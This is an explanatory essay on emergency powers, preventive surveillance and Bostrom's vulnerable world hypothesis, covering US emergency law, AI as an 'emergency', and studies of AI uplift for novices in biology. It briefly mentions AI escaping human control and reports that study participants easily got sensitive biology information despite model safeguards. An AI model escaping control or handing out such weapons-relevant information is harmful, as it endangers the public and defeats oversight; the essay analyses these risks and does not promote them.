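# Emergency powers and preventive surveillance as responses to civilizational risk

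## What emergency powers, preventive surveillance and civilizational risk are

An emergency power authorizes a government to exceed its normal limits for the duration of a crisis. Preventive surveillance means watching people nobody yet suspects, in order to find and stop the few who would do great harm. Governments have long used both against war, rebellion and terrorism. Some writers on extreme risk argue that a danger to civilization as a whole could justify stronger measures than any of those did, such as constant surveillance of everyone or a policed ban on a whole line of technology. Critics reply that such extensive powers are themselves among the worst dangers a society can face.

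Artificial intelligence has recently been described as an emergency. On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the US Senate that "AI is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress." His prepared remarks, which *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) previewed that morning, drew on warnings of human extinction from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field. Sanders conceded that the fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

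Sanders's speech changed no law. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. No vote followed the speech, and the bill he wants passed had sat in a Senate committee since September.

### Emergency as a description and as a legal power

Sanders was describing a situation as an emergency. Anyone can do that, aptly or with exaggeration, without changing anybody's rights or duties. A declaration by the official named in the law can change them, much as a judge's sentence does. Under the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, powers that Congress has reserved for a national emergency take effect only when the president specifically declares one.

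President Trump made a declaration of that second sort on 26 August 2026, three months before the speech, when he signed the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an executive order about foreign-made equipment in the high-voltage electricity grid. The order prohibits buying, importing or installing such equipment where the Secretary of Energy finds both a link to a listed kind of foreign supplier and an undue risk, such as sabotage. The Secretary may also make owners disconnect or remove equipment installed before the order. Trump drew the authority from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a separate statute that lets a president restrict economic dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency.

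The word "emergency" doesn't reliably show what kind of measure is involved. The senator who used it was asking for an ordinary statute, which both chambers would have to pass, while the president imposed prohibitions without going back to Congress for a vote.

The National Emergencies Act leaves the question of what counts as a national emergency to the "near total discretion" of the president, according to a speaker in Lawfare's *Bob Bauer and Liza Goitein on Emergency Powers Reform*. If that is right, the main restraint on a declaration is political, and a public that already thinks of AI as an emergency will probably resist one less. Frazier (2026) worries in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that growing concern about catastrophic AI risk may make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any actual emergency occurs. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025),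 a law blog, however, urges courts to enforce the ordinary meaning of "emergency", which is a sudden and unexpected crisis. The post quotes a House of Representatives report, written when Congress was making the economic powers statute, that describes emergencies as "by their nature rare and brief." A danger that experts have been forecasting for years does not fit that meaning well.

In bureaucratic use, "emergency" can mean little more than a category of planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities are extending their national emergency framework, which covers prevention, warning, response and recovery, to advanced AI. The paper suggests that the early phases include testing models for dangerous capabilities before release and planning safety measures in advance, neither of which requires suspending anyone's rights.

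Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, describes emergency powers as special authorities meant for extraordinary, unexpected crises, and complains that presidents have too often tried to turn them into unlimited authority. An emergency declaration usually triggers these powers, but it is not essential. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, includes the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which requires no such declaration, because it confers extraordinary powers to meet extraordinary circumstances. Under the act, a president may in wartime summarily detain and deport people born in enemy nations.

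In the United States, at least, emergency powers are still subject to law even when they exceed the limits that normally bind the government. Goitein notes that the Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, although modern presidents have increasingly claimed inherent ones. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* says that the Constitution does not provide for suspending any of its provisions in an emergency except habeas corpus, the right of a prisoner to have a court examine the detention, and that courts can review disputes over how a president uses emergency authority. Most of the powers come from Congress. Elena Chachko writes on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment that roughly 150 statutory provisions delegate emergency authority. Congress has therefore usually written the exception in advance, so the executive does not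 have to return to it for approval when an emergency arises.

### Dangers to civilization

Civilizational risk is the risk of harm great enough to devastate civilization worldwide, whether or not humanity dies out. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A nuclear war that killed half the world's people would be a civilizational catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt civilization over the next three centuries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Existential Risks* (2002). He counts even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as "endurable" because humanity could eventually recover. He adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such a regime could be terminal for a persecuted group.

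American law now has its own, slightly different definitions. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, "existential risk" covers only human extinction. "Global catastrophic risk" covers events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back" human civilization at the global scale, which is a lower threshold than devastation. The definitions come from a 2022 act, where they have the modest role of setting the scope of an assessment that the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency must coordinate, with a report to Congress every ten years.

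Philosophers have found these concepts hard to define precisely. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that if Earth became uninhabitable while humans or their successors were flourishing on other planets, this should not count as an existential catastrophe, since physical location has no intrinsic moral importance. The difference between the statutory definition and Bostrom's matters more here. A permanent world tyranny in which everyone was alive and adequately fed would fall outside the statutory definition, but it would meet Bostrom's if it closed off most of what humanity could have become. On his definition, a government that built total surveillance to prevent an existential catastrophe might cause one.

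Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. It gives existential risk special weight because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. People can fear a civilizational catastrophe without being longtermists, since it would also harm people alive today. But an argument that uses the size of the future to justify drastic measures now depends on longtermism or a similar view.

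The dangers themselves are a mixed lot. The examples in the 2022 act run from nuclear war and severe pandemics to abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, and the dangers of new technologies. Four examples are enough to show how differently they bear on liberty:

- A large asteroid on course for Earth has no accomplices. The remedy is telescopes and a spacecraft that can deflect it, which cost money and infringe hardly anyone's rights.
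- Nuclear war lies in the hands of a few governments. Treaties, inspections and reliable command systems bear on it directly, and watching ordinary citizens does little.
- An engineered pandemic might need only a small team with the right training, or conceivably one person. If so, a government that wanted to be sure of stopping it would have to keep an eye on a great many innocent biologists.
- With advanced AI the feared agent may be the system itself, once it has escaped human control. The largest models come from a small number of companies with very large data centers, so a government could begin by watching those and leave households alone, for as long as that stays true.

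The case for emergency powers or preventive surveillance therefore depends on how large the danger is, who could cause the harm, and whether restraining people would prevent it.

### The limits at stake

In a working democracy, elected bodies make the law and courts can strike down unlawful acts by officials. Police need a judge's warrant to search a home or read private messages. The state may not detain people without charge, and scientists are free to choose their research and publish their findings.

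Each of these limits could make it harder to stop a catastrophe. A warrant requires grounds for suspicion, but a search for an unknown person with a dangerous virus begins without any. A criminal charge requires an offense, but in this case the police would want to prevent the offense. A legislature takes months to pass a bill. Nobody can withdraw a recipe for a more transmissible pathogen once it has been published.

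Ordinary criminal law can work despite some failures. A law against murder does its job if it deters most would-be killers and punishes most of the rest. But a law against releasing a civilization-ending pathogen would fail completely at the first breach, and there might be no court left to try the culprit. This is the appeal of preventive policing, which uses surveillance and interception to stop people before they act.

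The reasons for the limits still apply when the danger is large. A warrant protects people against mistaken or malicious officials, and frightened officials may well be mistaken more often.

### Three kinds of measure

People who discuss drastic responses to extreme risk often run together three things that a government might do.

A government might suspend the ordinary limits on its power during a crisis. For example, if someone released an engineered virus, the government might let police search homes without warrants and hold suspects without charge for sixty days, and promise to restore the old rules afterward.

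A government might set up permanent surveillance by ordinary law. For example, a legislature could pass a statute requiring every telephone company to send each customer's location to a government office, which would look for patterns that suggest a plot. Nobody would have declared an emergency, the statute would have no end date, and the courts would stay open.

Or it might pass a strict ban as ordinary law. The United States already makes it a crime for a private person to possess a chemical weapon, and few people regard this as a step toward dictatorship. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill behind Sanders's speech, would be another such law. It would permanently ban AI that far surpasses human abilities and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*,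 from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

An objection that is fatal to one of these measures may not apply to the others. The objection that emergency powers outlive the emergency is a strong one against a suspension of limits, which is defended entirely on the ground that it will end. A sunset clause (a provision that ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it) partly answers this objection. It doesn't apply to the telephone statute, which nobody said would end. The objections to that statute are that innocent people are watched permanently and that a later, worse government inherits the apparatus. None of these objections has much to do with a prohibition on nerve gas. People may object to a ban on a line of research because it closes off inquiry and forfeits the technology's benefits, but even if that objection is decisive, it doesn't apply to sixty days of warrantless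 searches.

The same goes for the charge that drastic measures bypass democracy. This charge is serious against a decree but much weaker against a bill that has passed both chambers and survived court review. A critic may still think such a bill unjust, since majorities sometimes vote for unjust things.

The separation has its limits, because a ban has to be enforced, and how much surveillance that takes depends on what the law forbids. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant without reading anybody's mail. But a ban on something a person could do in a kitchen could not be enforced without surveillance of people's homes. In that case, the objections to permanent surveillance also count against the ban.

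Measures also change from one kind into another. A legislature can copy a temporary police power into permanent law after the crisis has passed. A president can use an emergency order to impose a ban that might instead have gone through Congress, as Trump did with grid equipment. Judging such a measure requires asking separately what it does to people, what legal authority it rests on, and when it ends.

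Two questions need separate answers. The first is whether a danger to civilization could justify any of these measures in principle, supposing the danger is real and the measure would work. The second is whether real governments would use such powers for their intended purpose and give them up afterwards. Someone can consistently believe that a flawless surveillance system would be justified if it prevented extinction, and that no actual government would run one flawlessly. Sanders's preference for being safe over being sorry is easy to follow when the proposal is a pause that Congress votes for and can later repeal. It is much less clear which choice is safer when the proposal is a power to watch everyone, or to detain people who have done nothing yet.

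## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its case for preventive policing

Several writers had worried that a few people could cause a catastrophe before anyone developed this worry into a full argument for surveillance. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century, partly because biotechnology might let a handful of people kill very many, by malice or by mistake. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to such dangers in *Catastrophe* (2004) and thought that some loss of civil liberty could be justified. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that human moral psychology, which evolved in small groups, is poorly suited to modern destructive power. They proposed research into biomedical ways to improve people's moral dispositions,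 and argued that liberal democracies may also need more surveillance.

The fullest version of the argument came in 2019 from Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper in the journal *Global Policy*.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they can't uninvent a technology.

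Bostrom's main example changes one fact about physics. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, but in his example anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would see the danger and try to keep the discovery quiet. Few of his colleagues would stop publishing unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the secret. The US government might close every physics department in the country, but the expelled students would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. Scientists abroad would discover the method themselves. The police could confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and punish possession harshly, and many cities would still be destroyed. Bostrom calls this the optimistic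 scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order collapses entirely.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that will very probably devastate civilization, unless the world has first moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

That condition, roughly the present world order, has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people well enough to stop virtually every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. Murder, for example, still happens even though it is illegal everywhere. Second, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many act for money, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom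 calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which today would be about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. He estimates that this death toll, as a share of population, is more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. He set the threshold below extinction because he thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the destruction of whole regions. So, unlike some arguments about extreme risk, his doesn't depend on longtermism.

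Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four ways for a world to be vulnerable

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance of ordinary people is central to only one of them.

In the Type-1 or "easy bomb" case, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. The more harm one success does, the less easy it has to be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a single small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, one successful team would be enough, and Bostrom would expect devastation within a few years.

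Type-2a vulnerabilities involve powerful actors with ordinary motives. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each superpower could easily track the other's missile submarines. Neither side could then count on being able to retaliate, so whoever struck first would have the advantage, and mutual fear might start a war. He notes that a race to build superintelligent AI could work similarly if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

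Type-2b harm comes from the combined actions of many people, none of whom needs to be powerful. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, driving and heating might have caused 15 or 20 degrees of warming. Type-0 covers accidents, such as a physics experiment that would turn the planet into strange matter. Physicists consider the chance of that negligible, but experts do miscalculate. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

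Monitoring every citizen would do little to prevent a first strike or a runaway experiment. Emissions build up slowly, so a government can punish polluters afterward and tolerate a few who go unpunished. Bostrom concedes that states with tighter control over their people may fight worse wars. He looks to strong global governance, an authority that can make states cooperate, to deal with the arms race and the climate, and thinks the easy bomb might require it as well. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everybody else.

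### The argument for preventive policing

Bostrom doesn't set out his case as a list, but it amounts to this:

1. If technological development continues, it may well give individuals or small groups the means to devastate civilization.
2. A few people would use those means, and no punishment would deter them.
3. Secrecy, control of materials, efforts to change people's motives and a general halt to invention would not reliably stop them.
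4. The only general protection left is to intercept every attempt before it succeeds, which requires close surveillance of everyone.
5. A surveillance system takes years to build, while the danger could arrive with a few days' warning.
6. So there is a reason to build the system in advance, and the reason is stronger the more probable the danger is.

The case for preventive policing depends largely on ruling out milder measures. Bostrom regards secrecy as a stopgap because another team will eventually make any discovery that one team suppresses. When many people can each decide independently whether to publish, the chance that at least one will approaches certainty as their number grows, even if nearly all of them think publishing would be a mistake.

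Controlling materials works well for enriched uranium, but it would not work for glass, batteries, or anything else that was already in every town when somebody discovered the dangerous use. Deterrence stops most criminals, but the apocalyptic residual includes people who would act even if they were sure of being caught. Ending technological development altogether would require close to a worldwide halt to invention, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe.

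Bostrom doubts that changed motives would help, because he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be. One user might kill a million people, ten million, or a billion, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the number of users lowers the total damage by only three-tenths of a step. If the uncertainty spans four steps, from a million deaths per user to ten billion, halving the number of users makes the difference between devastation and survival in 7 or 8 percent of cases.

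### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which the inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that a government could use such a system for other purposes.

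Bostrom suggests that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, continuous monitoring of the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. The share would actually be about 1.2 percent, since monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would cost about $1.08 trillion and world GDP that year was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates. It falls below 1 percent only if GDP is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. The difference hardly matters to his argument, because the world spends more than 1.2 percent of GDP on its armed forces and he expects the system to recover much of its cost by reducing ordinary crime. The $140 figure is a supposition about future prices, not an estimate of what the tags would cost today.

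A government without universal monitoring might resort to detention. Bostrom mentions a policy of locking people up whenever "unreliable indicators" suggest a greater than 1 percent probability that they will try to destroy a city or do something worse. If the indicators gave the odds correctly, about 99 out of every 100 people detained at that threshold would be innocent. But a 1 percent chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 lives for each suspect who stays free. Bostrom predicts that after the ruin of a few great cities the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, though he doesn't say that they would be right. His notes also mention milder versions, such as barring weak suspects from dangerous equipment or making only people on a watch list wear the tag.

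### How reliable the policing would have to be

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. Suppose that each of them makes one attempt, that a single success would devastate civilization, and that the police stop each attempt independently with probability *p*. The chance that nobody succeeds is then *p*^8000. For that chance to be 90 percent, *p* must be 0.9^(1/8000), or about 99.9987 percent, which means the police can miss only about one attempt in 76,000.

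Ordinary standards of excellence come nowhere near this. If the police stopped 99.9 percent of attempts, about eight would get through, and the chance of none at all would be about one in 3,000. The requirement does loosen if the undeterrable are rarer than Bostrom supposes:

| Undeterrable people | Number among 8 billion | Interception rate needed for a 90 percent chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
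| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 99.9987% |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 99.987% |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 99.87% |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 98.7% |

The required interception rate also falls if each successful attack destroys only one city, since the extreme figures apply to weapons that can destroy civilization in a single use. A police force that stopped 99 percent of 8,000 bombers would let through about 80. That would be the worst event in history, but it might well fall short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

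The model is too optimistic in other respects. New would-be destroyers grow up every year. If 8,000 of them tried annually, a system with a 90 percent chance of stopping them all in one year would have only a 35 percent chance of doing so for ten years. Attempts would not be independent, because a plotter who found a blind spot could tell others about it. A system sensitive enough to miss almost nobody would probably also raise many false alarms.

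Changing people's motives is more useful than Bostrom allows, at least where policing is already good. At an interception rate of 99.9987 percent, cutting the number of attempts from 8,000 to 4,000 raises the chance of escaping disaster from 90 to about 95 percent. That halves the remaining risk, compared with the 5 or 10 percent reduction he expects when nobody is policing.

### Why the system would have to come first

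Bostrom argues that if governments wait until a particular danger comes into view, they may not have time to respond. A leading laboratory might publish a paper one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities would then have days or perhaps hours to act, whereas the Panopticon would take many years to build, not counting the years needed to win political support.

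So Bostrom considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this would mean "turnkey totalitarianism", a surveillance system built for limited use that a later government could switch to total control. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the police activated only with a warrant for years, until somebody panicked or a worse government took over. Bostrom replies that designers could divide control of the system among several independent parties, and that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. He adds that even if the risk of totalitarianism did rise on balance, accepting it might be worthwhile.

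The timing argument makes it hard to keep such a power temporary. An emergency power begins when the emergency does, but this system would have to exist beforehand, and it might be needed forever because nobody can uninvent the technology. It would be permanent surveillance under ordinary law, and a sunset clause would defeat its purpose. A government would also have no obvious point at which to conclude that it had been wrong to build the system, since even a century without a black ball would not rule out one soon afterward.

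The argument for building surveillance before it is needed also applies to vaccine factories, air filters and disease monitoring, which take years to set up and would be useful against natural pandemics in the meantime. An unused vaccine factory is expensive, but it is less dangerous than an unused system of total surveillance, which exposes the public every year to the chance that someone will switch it on.

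### Is Bostrom recommending it?

Readers disagree sharply about whether Bostrom is recommending preventive policing. Those who think he is point out that he published in a policy journal, with a box of "policy implications". In the box, he writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions of this kind would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before the invention exists. In his last paragraph, he tells readers who can influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general solution. Some critics add that hedges do little to limit the effect of such a text, because readers may become more open to mass surveillance whatever the author intended.

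Bostrom's defenders read the paper more accurately. He concludes only that there is a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. He explicitly declines to judge the overall balance. He lists dangers such as despotism, conformity and a world government captured by a bad ideology, and he suggests starting with narrow measures in biotechnology. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply for the same journal, Ćirković treats the harsher readings as misunderstandings, since Bostrom's measures grow more drastic only in proportion to the threat.

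Still, a pro tanto reason settles little until someone estimates its weight. Bostrom makes the weight roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he gives no probability. He also says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance, on the ground that they are already well known. A legislator who read the paper carefully would learn that there is a reason for universal surveillance, but not whether that reason is strong enough to justify it.

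### How many people want mass destruction

Bostrom supports his figure of more than one person in a million with general observations about human diversity. He argues that people differ enough that some small fraction will choose any given action, however immoral or self-defeating, whether from hatred, delusion, revenge, extortion or curiosity. He points to malicious hackers, who already disrupt whole cities' services for similar motives, but grants that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

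It is hard to deny that some such people exist. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot, whose profession screens its members, deliberately flew his plane into a mountainside and killed 149 other people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had also sought nuclear and biological weapons.

People who want to kill a billion others may be rarer, by a factor of a thousand or more, than people willing to kill a planeload of strangers along with themselves. Many terrorists want things that would be worthless in a ruined world, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. Those who want destruction for its own sake may also be worse at organizing it. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack killed nobody. If just one person in a billion were both willing and able to kill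 on that scale, about eight such people would be alive today.

Even an apocalyptic residual of eight people is too large if any one of them could end civilization. Its size therefore matters more to which solutions are realistic than to whether there is a problem. Good detective work and some luck might be enough to stop eight people, but would not be enough to stop 8,000.

The size of the apocalyptic residual may also depend on policy. Ćirković objects to treating the residual as a fixed list of people and suggests that totalitarianism can turn someone into a member. He illustrates this with Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He fears a vicious circle in which creeping surveillance radicalizes more people, whose existence then justifies more surveillance. His example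 is fictional, and he offers the effect as a hypothesis for research. In the model above, if a Panopticon caused the number of attempts to double from 8,000 to 16,000, its chance of success would fall from 90 to 81 percent.

### Defensive technology and targeted controls

The most common objection to the case for surveillance is that less drastic measures would be enough. For example, sufficiently good vaccines, masks and air filtration might make an attack with an engineered virus pointless without any surveillance.

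Bostrom's defenders reply that a technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely in the world as it stands. If masks would prevent the devastation, the technology is not a Type-1 vulnerability. They are right, but this makes the failure of milder measures partly a matter of definition. The argument then depends almost entirely on whether a technology that defeats all of those measures will ever exist, which the definition cannot show.

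Where possible, Bostrom favors having defenses ready before a dangerous technology arrives, or soon after. His principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For instance, he would discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium and fund disease monitoring. He doubts that this is enough by itself, because for some technologies attack may permanently keep its advantage over defense.

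The principle also requires someone to know which technologies are which. Ćirković proposes a systematic map of possible technologies, so that people can identify the black balls and avoid drawing them. He grants that critics may find this impossibly complex, and answers that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Their past errors justify trying but give little reason to expect success. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks who would pay. Safety is largely a public good, so markets supply too little of it, and he suggests taxing technologies that harm third parties, possibly including dangerous AI.

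Some enthusiasts for progress draw the opposite conclusion and want to speed up everything, arguing that protective inventions would then arrive sooner too. But a defense still has to be deployed after it is invented. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people before it protects them.

Targeted controls are a more practical alternative, and Bostrom lists several himself. Governments could license amateur biologists, check the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and make suppliers verify their customers. They could also require people to order DNA from a few closely monitored companies, which would screen each order for dangerous sequences, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These rules would burden some thousands of laboratories and their customers rather than the world's 8 billion people. Bostrom sees two weaknesses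 in the existing controls on pathogens. The controls differ from country to country, so a malicious buyer can look for the laxest, and they concentrate on physical samples even though information is increasingly the greater worry.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that combines nine layers of defense. The analysts think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but mostly won't stop a state, which other governments have to deter. Several mediocre layers can together provide near-perfect protection. If five independent controls each stop nine attempts in ten, only one attempt in 100,000 gets past all five, which is better than the one in 76,000 that the police would need in the case of the 8,000. Real controls are less independent, since a person clever enough to get past one is more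 likely to get past the next. Several imperfect controls are also much harder for a tyrant to misuse than cameras around everyone's neck.

If the dangerous ingredients are as common as glass, these controls fail and Bostrom's argument applies in full. But a biological attacker still needs special materials, equipment and skill, so for now the controls look like the better investment in biology.

### Whether mass destruction is getting easier

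Bostrom fears what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", which are cheap, simple instructions for causing immense destruction. Nielsen contrasts the vulnerable world hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such recipes are extremely unlikely ever to make catastrophe near-inevitable, even without stronger policing. He complains that most people who work on technology assume a friendly world without arguing for it. He also concedes that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies.

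Somewhat reassuringly, a dangerous technology can stay difficult to build for a long time. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one.

Humanity's survival so far shouldn't reassure us much more than that. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen naturally or by chance, as Nielsen points out, while a scientist who understands the subject can search directly for the dangerous ones. Experts' predictions can also be badly wrong. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

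Civilization might also collapse without a destructive technology or an attacker for the police to intercept. David Manheim argued in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that growing complexity can itself make civilization so fragile that it eventually breaks down.

The best evidence that the barriers are falling concerns whether AI lets beginners do biology that once took years of training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off.

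The AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did tend to reach more of the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. That estimate's uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been a slight hindrance or a large help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

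The trial's result is reassuring up to a point. The organizers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Success also would not have shown that someone could carry out a biological attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials in secret or join the steps into one process. Still, it is a little unsettling that nine of the 153 beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks with no one to teach them.

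The results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices with only the internet. Those with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, and the AI models working alone often did better still. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants, and answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. Together, the two experiments suggest that by 2025 AI had largely removed the shortage of knowledge but not of practical skill.

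Newer evidence suggests that this understates the danger. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations that participants in the laboratory trial had with the AI. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. So bad instructions, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, held some of the beginners back, and AI companies have been correcting that problem quickly.

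Other recent evidence is mixed. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026). The same article reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found models improving at biology questions but still struggling to design a piece of DNA from start to finish. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) notes that quite a few scientists think the existing safeguards are sufficient.

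Automation could matter more than better advice. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a Sequitur Research evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory procedure OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra model could carry out by itself on harmless organisms. If machines come to do the delicate work reliably, the need for skill, which stopped most of the 153 beginners, will no longer protect anyone, and the number of people able to make a dangerous virus will depend mainly on how many can get the machines and materials. A government could control access to these without watching everybody if it acted before the machines became commonplace.

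## Whether the size of the stakes can justify suspending rights

Bostrom shows at most that there is a reason for preventive policing. Anyone who wants to act on it has to explain why that reason outweighs the rights of the people whom the police would watch or detain. The usual explanation is the size of the stakes, and the argument runs like this:

1. A government may override people's rights when it must do so to avert a great enough disaster.
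2. The collapse of civilization would be a great enough disaster.
3. A certain measure, such as universal surveillance or detention without charge, would make collapse less likely.
4. So the government may adopt the measure.

Most people accept the first two premises once they think of an extreme enough case, such as quarantining one innocent man for a week to save a billion lives. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is about what a government must do to avert a disaster, while the third is only that the measure improves the odds. A measure that cut the risk of collapse from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would satisfy the third premise, and so might something as mild as handing out leaflets. A defender of the argument also has to show that the measure reduces the risk by a lot, that nothing milder would do as well, and that the measure would not cause another disaster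 of similar size.

### Rights with a threshold

Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give his organs to five dying ones. Absolutists would forbid the killing even if it saved a million people. Threshold deontologists think a right holds until the harm averted is large enough, and that beyond this point the consequences determine whether violating it is permissible. Even Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is one of the strictest modern defenses of individual rights, left open whether a government might violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

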